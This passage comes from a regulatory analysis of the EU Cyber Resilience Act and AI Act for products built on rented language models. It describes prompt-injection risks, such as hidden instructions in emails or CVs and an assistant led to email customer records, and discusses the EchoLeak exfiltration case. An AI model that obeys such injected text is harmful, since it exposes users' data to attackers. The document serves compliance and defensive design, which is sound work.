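A hosted model meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third when the developer rents a model that the provider offers to everyone. It probably still fails after fine-tuning, since the provider owns and runs the result. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the German security firm SCHUTZWERK, applies the same test to a storage service that a manufacturer rents. It concludes that the service isn't part of the product, but that the manufacturer has to assess it like any component, with due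 diligence in proportion to the risk. By this reasoning, a model reached over an API isn't strictly part of the product, but the manufacturer must treat it much like a bought-in part. This is an inference, since neither firm discusses language models, and no court has confirmed it.

Due diligence on such a part means working out what the product needs from it and then checking that the part provides it. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a vendor's summary of the draft guidance, lists evidence that a manufacturer may reuse for cloud services, such as proof that the supplier meets the EU's security rules for cloud providers or for the financial sector. This evidence can show that a provider protects its servers well, but not whether the model running on them follows instructions in a stranger's email. A manufacturer with a code-based case has an easier task, because the product needs very little from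 the model.

### Which duties apply now?

The duty to report took effect on 11 September 2026. It covers products already on the market, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by noze, a firm that sells compliance tools. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix.

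Prompt injection fits this procedure badly. The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) says this happens when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. A manufacturer whose logs don't record where each instruction came from may never reach that certainty. The 14-day deadline also depends on somebody finding a fix. The manufacturer can close a route by which data escapes, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, but may have to wait indefinitely for a model that resists the injected text.

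Manufacturers must also report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it. But Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception when the manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw. Providers openly admit that their models sometimes obey injected instructions, so manufacturers may often have nothing new to report.

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and two of them will be hard to meet with a rented model. A manufacturer must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, but a model snapshot that lasts 14 months would need replacing about four times in that period. The manufacturer must also test the product regularly, and Orrick explains that this means checking whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeating the old ones. A fixed file of 500 hostile emails wouldn't meet the testing duty for long.

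The Act is stricter about remaining risk than ETSI's standard, which lets operators choose controls based on cost and their own risk tolerance. According to Orrick, a manufacturer can't use its risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to justify leaving a risk in place under the Act. If the available measures can't reduce a risk to an appropriate level, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The penalty for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to noze.

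Nobody has yet defined what level of security against prompt injection is appropriate. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can normally presume that it complies, but cyberresilienceact.eu reported that on 27 July 2026 the EU had recognised no standards for this purpose. Until it does, each manufacturer has to make its own argument that it complies, and an assurance case is a sensible way to write that argument down.

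### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them documentation that helps them understand what the model can and can't do. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's release date, its permitted uses, the formats it accepts and information about its training data, but not attack success rates or advance notice of a changed filter. Providers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't oblige them to give their customers the detailed results.

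The Act's own cybersecurity requirements will cover high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. The system in David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction would therefore be high-risk, but a mail assistant for a bicycle shop normally would not. ETSI notes that a firm that only uses an AI system can be a "deployer" under the Act, but may become a "provider", with heavier duties, if it changes the system. The Commission may publish guidance on how the two Acts interact, according to Orrick.

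### Who should carry the risk?

Many developers would say that providers should bear more of the responsibility. Only the provider can retrain the model, and only the provider knows when a filter has changed or which attacks it has seen on other customers. It can also spread the cost of a better defence across all its customers, while small developers would each have to pay for their own. As long as customers bear nearly all the losses, the provider has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

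Providers can reply that they don't decide how much harm a successful attack can do. The same model, with the same weakness, may sort mail for one firm and control another's bank account. A provider liable for both firms' losses would in effect insure permission decisions it never saw, and would probably raise its prices for everyone or forbid the riskier uses. The developer can prevent the worst losses without the provider's help, as the code-based case shows.

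The Cyber Resilience Act mostly follows the second view by making the manufacturer responsible for the whole product. That seems right for the consequences of an attack, since the manufacturer chose the data and the tools. It works less well for information that only the provider has. A developer can't do due diligence on a filter that changes without notice, or compare attack rates when the provider doesn't publish the test conditions. It would be reasonable to require providers to disclose filter changes and test conditions, and to hold them liable for tools they run on their own servers. These requirements would be far less burdensome than a guarantee that the model never follows injected instructions, which no provider could honestly give.

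Some uses should wait, whoever is responsible, because they fall under David C's warning about systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He advises developers to judge the impact of an injection by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. He compares the present with the early years of SQL injection, when websites adopted databases long before most used the known protections. It took about a decade of breaches to change their habits, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as firms add language models to most of their applications.

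Waiting has a downside too, because people do the work more slowly in the meantime. A ban on every application with some remaining risk would also rule out the redesigned assistant.

David C's test separates these cases fairly well. An attacker with direct access to the redesigned assistant's model could choose a category and an order number, which is a risk the shop can accept. With direct access to the first assistant's tools, the same attacker could read every customer's record and email it to anyone, so the shop should not have connected that version to real mail.
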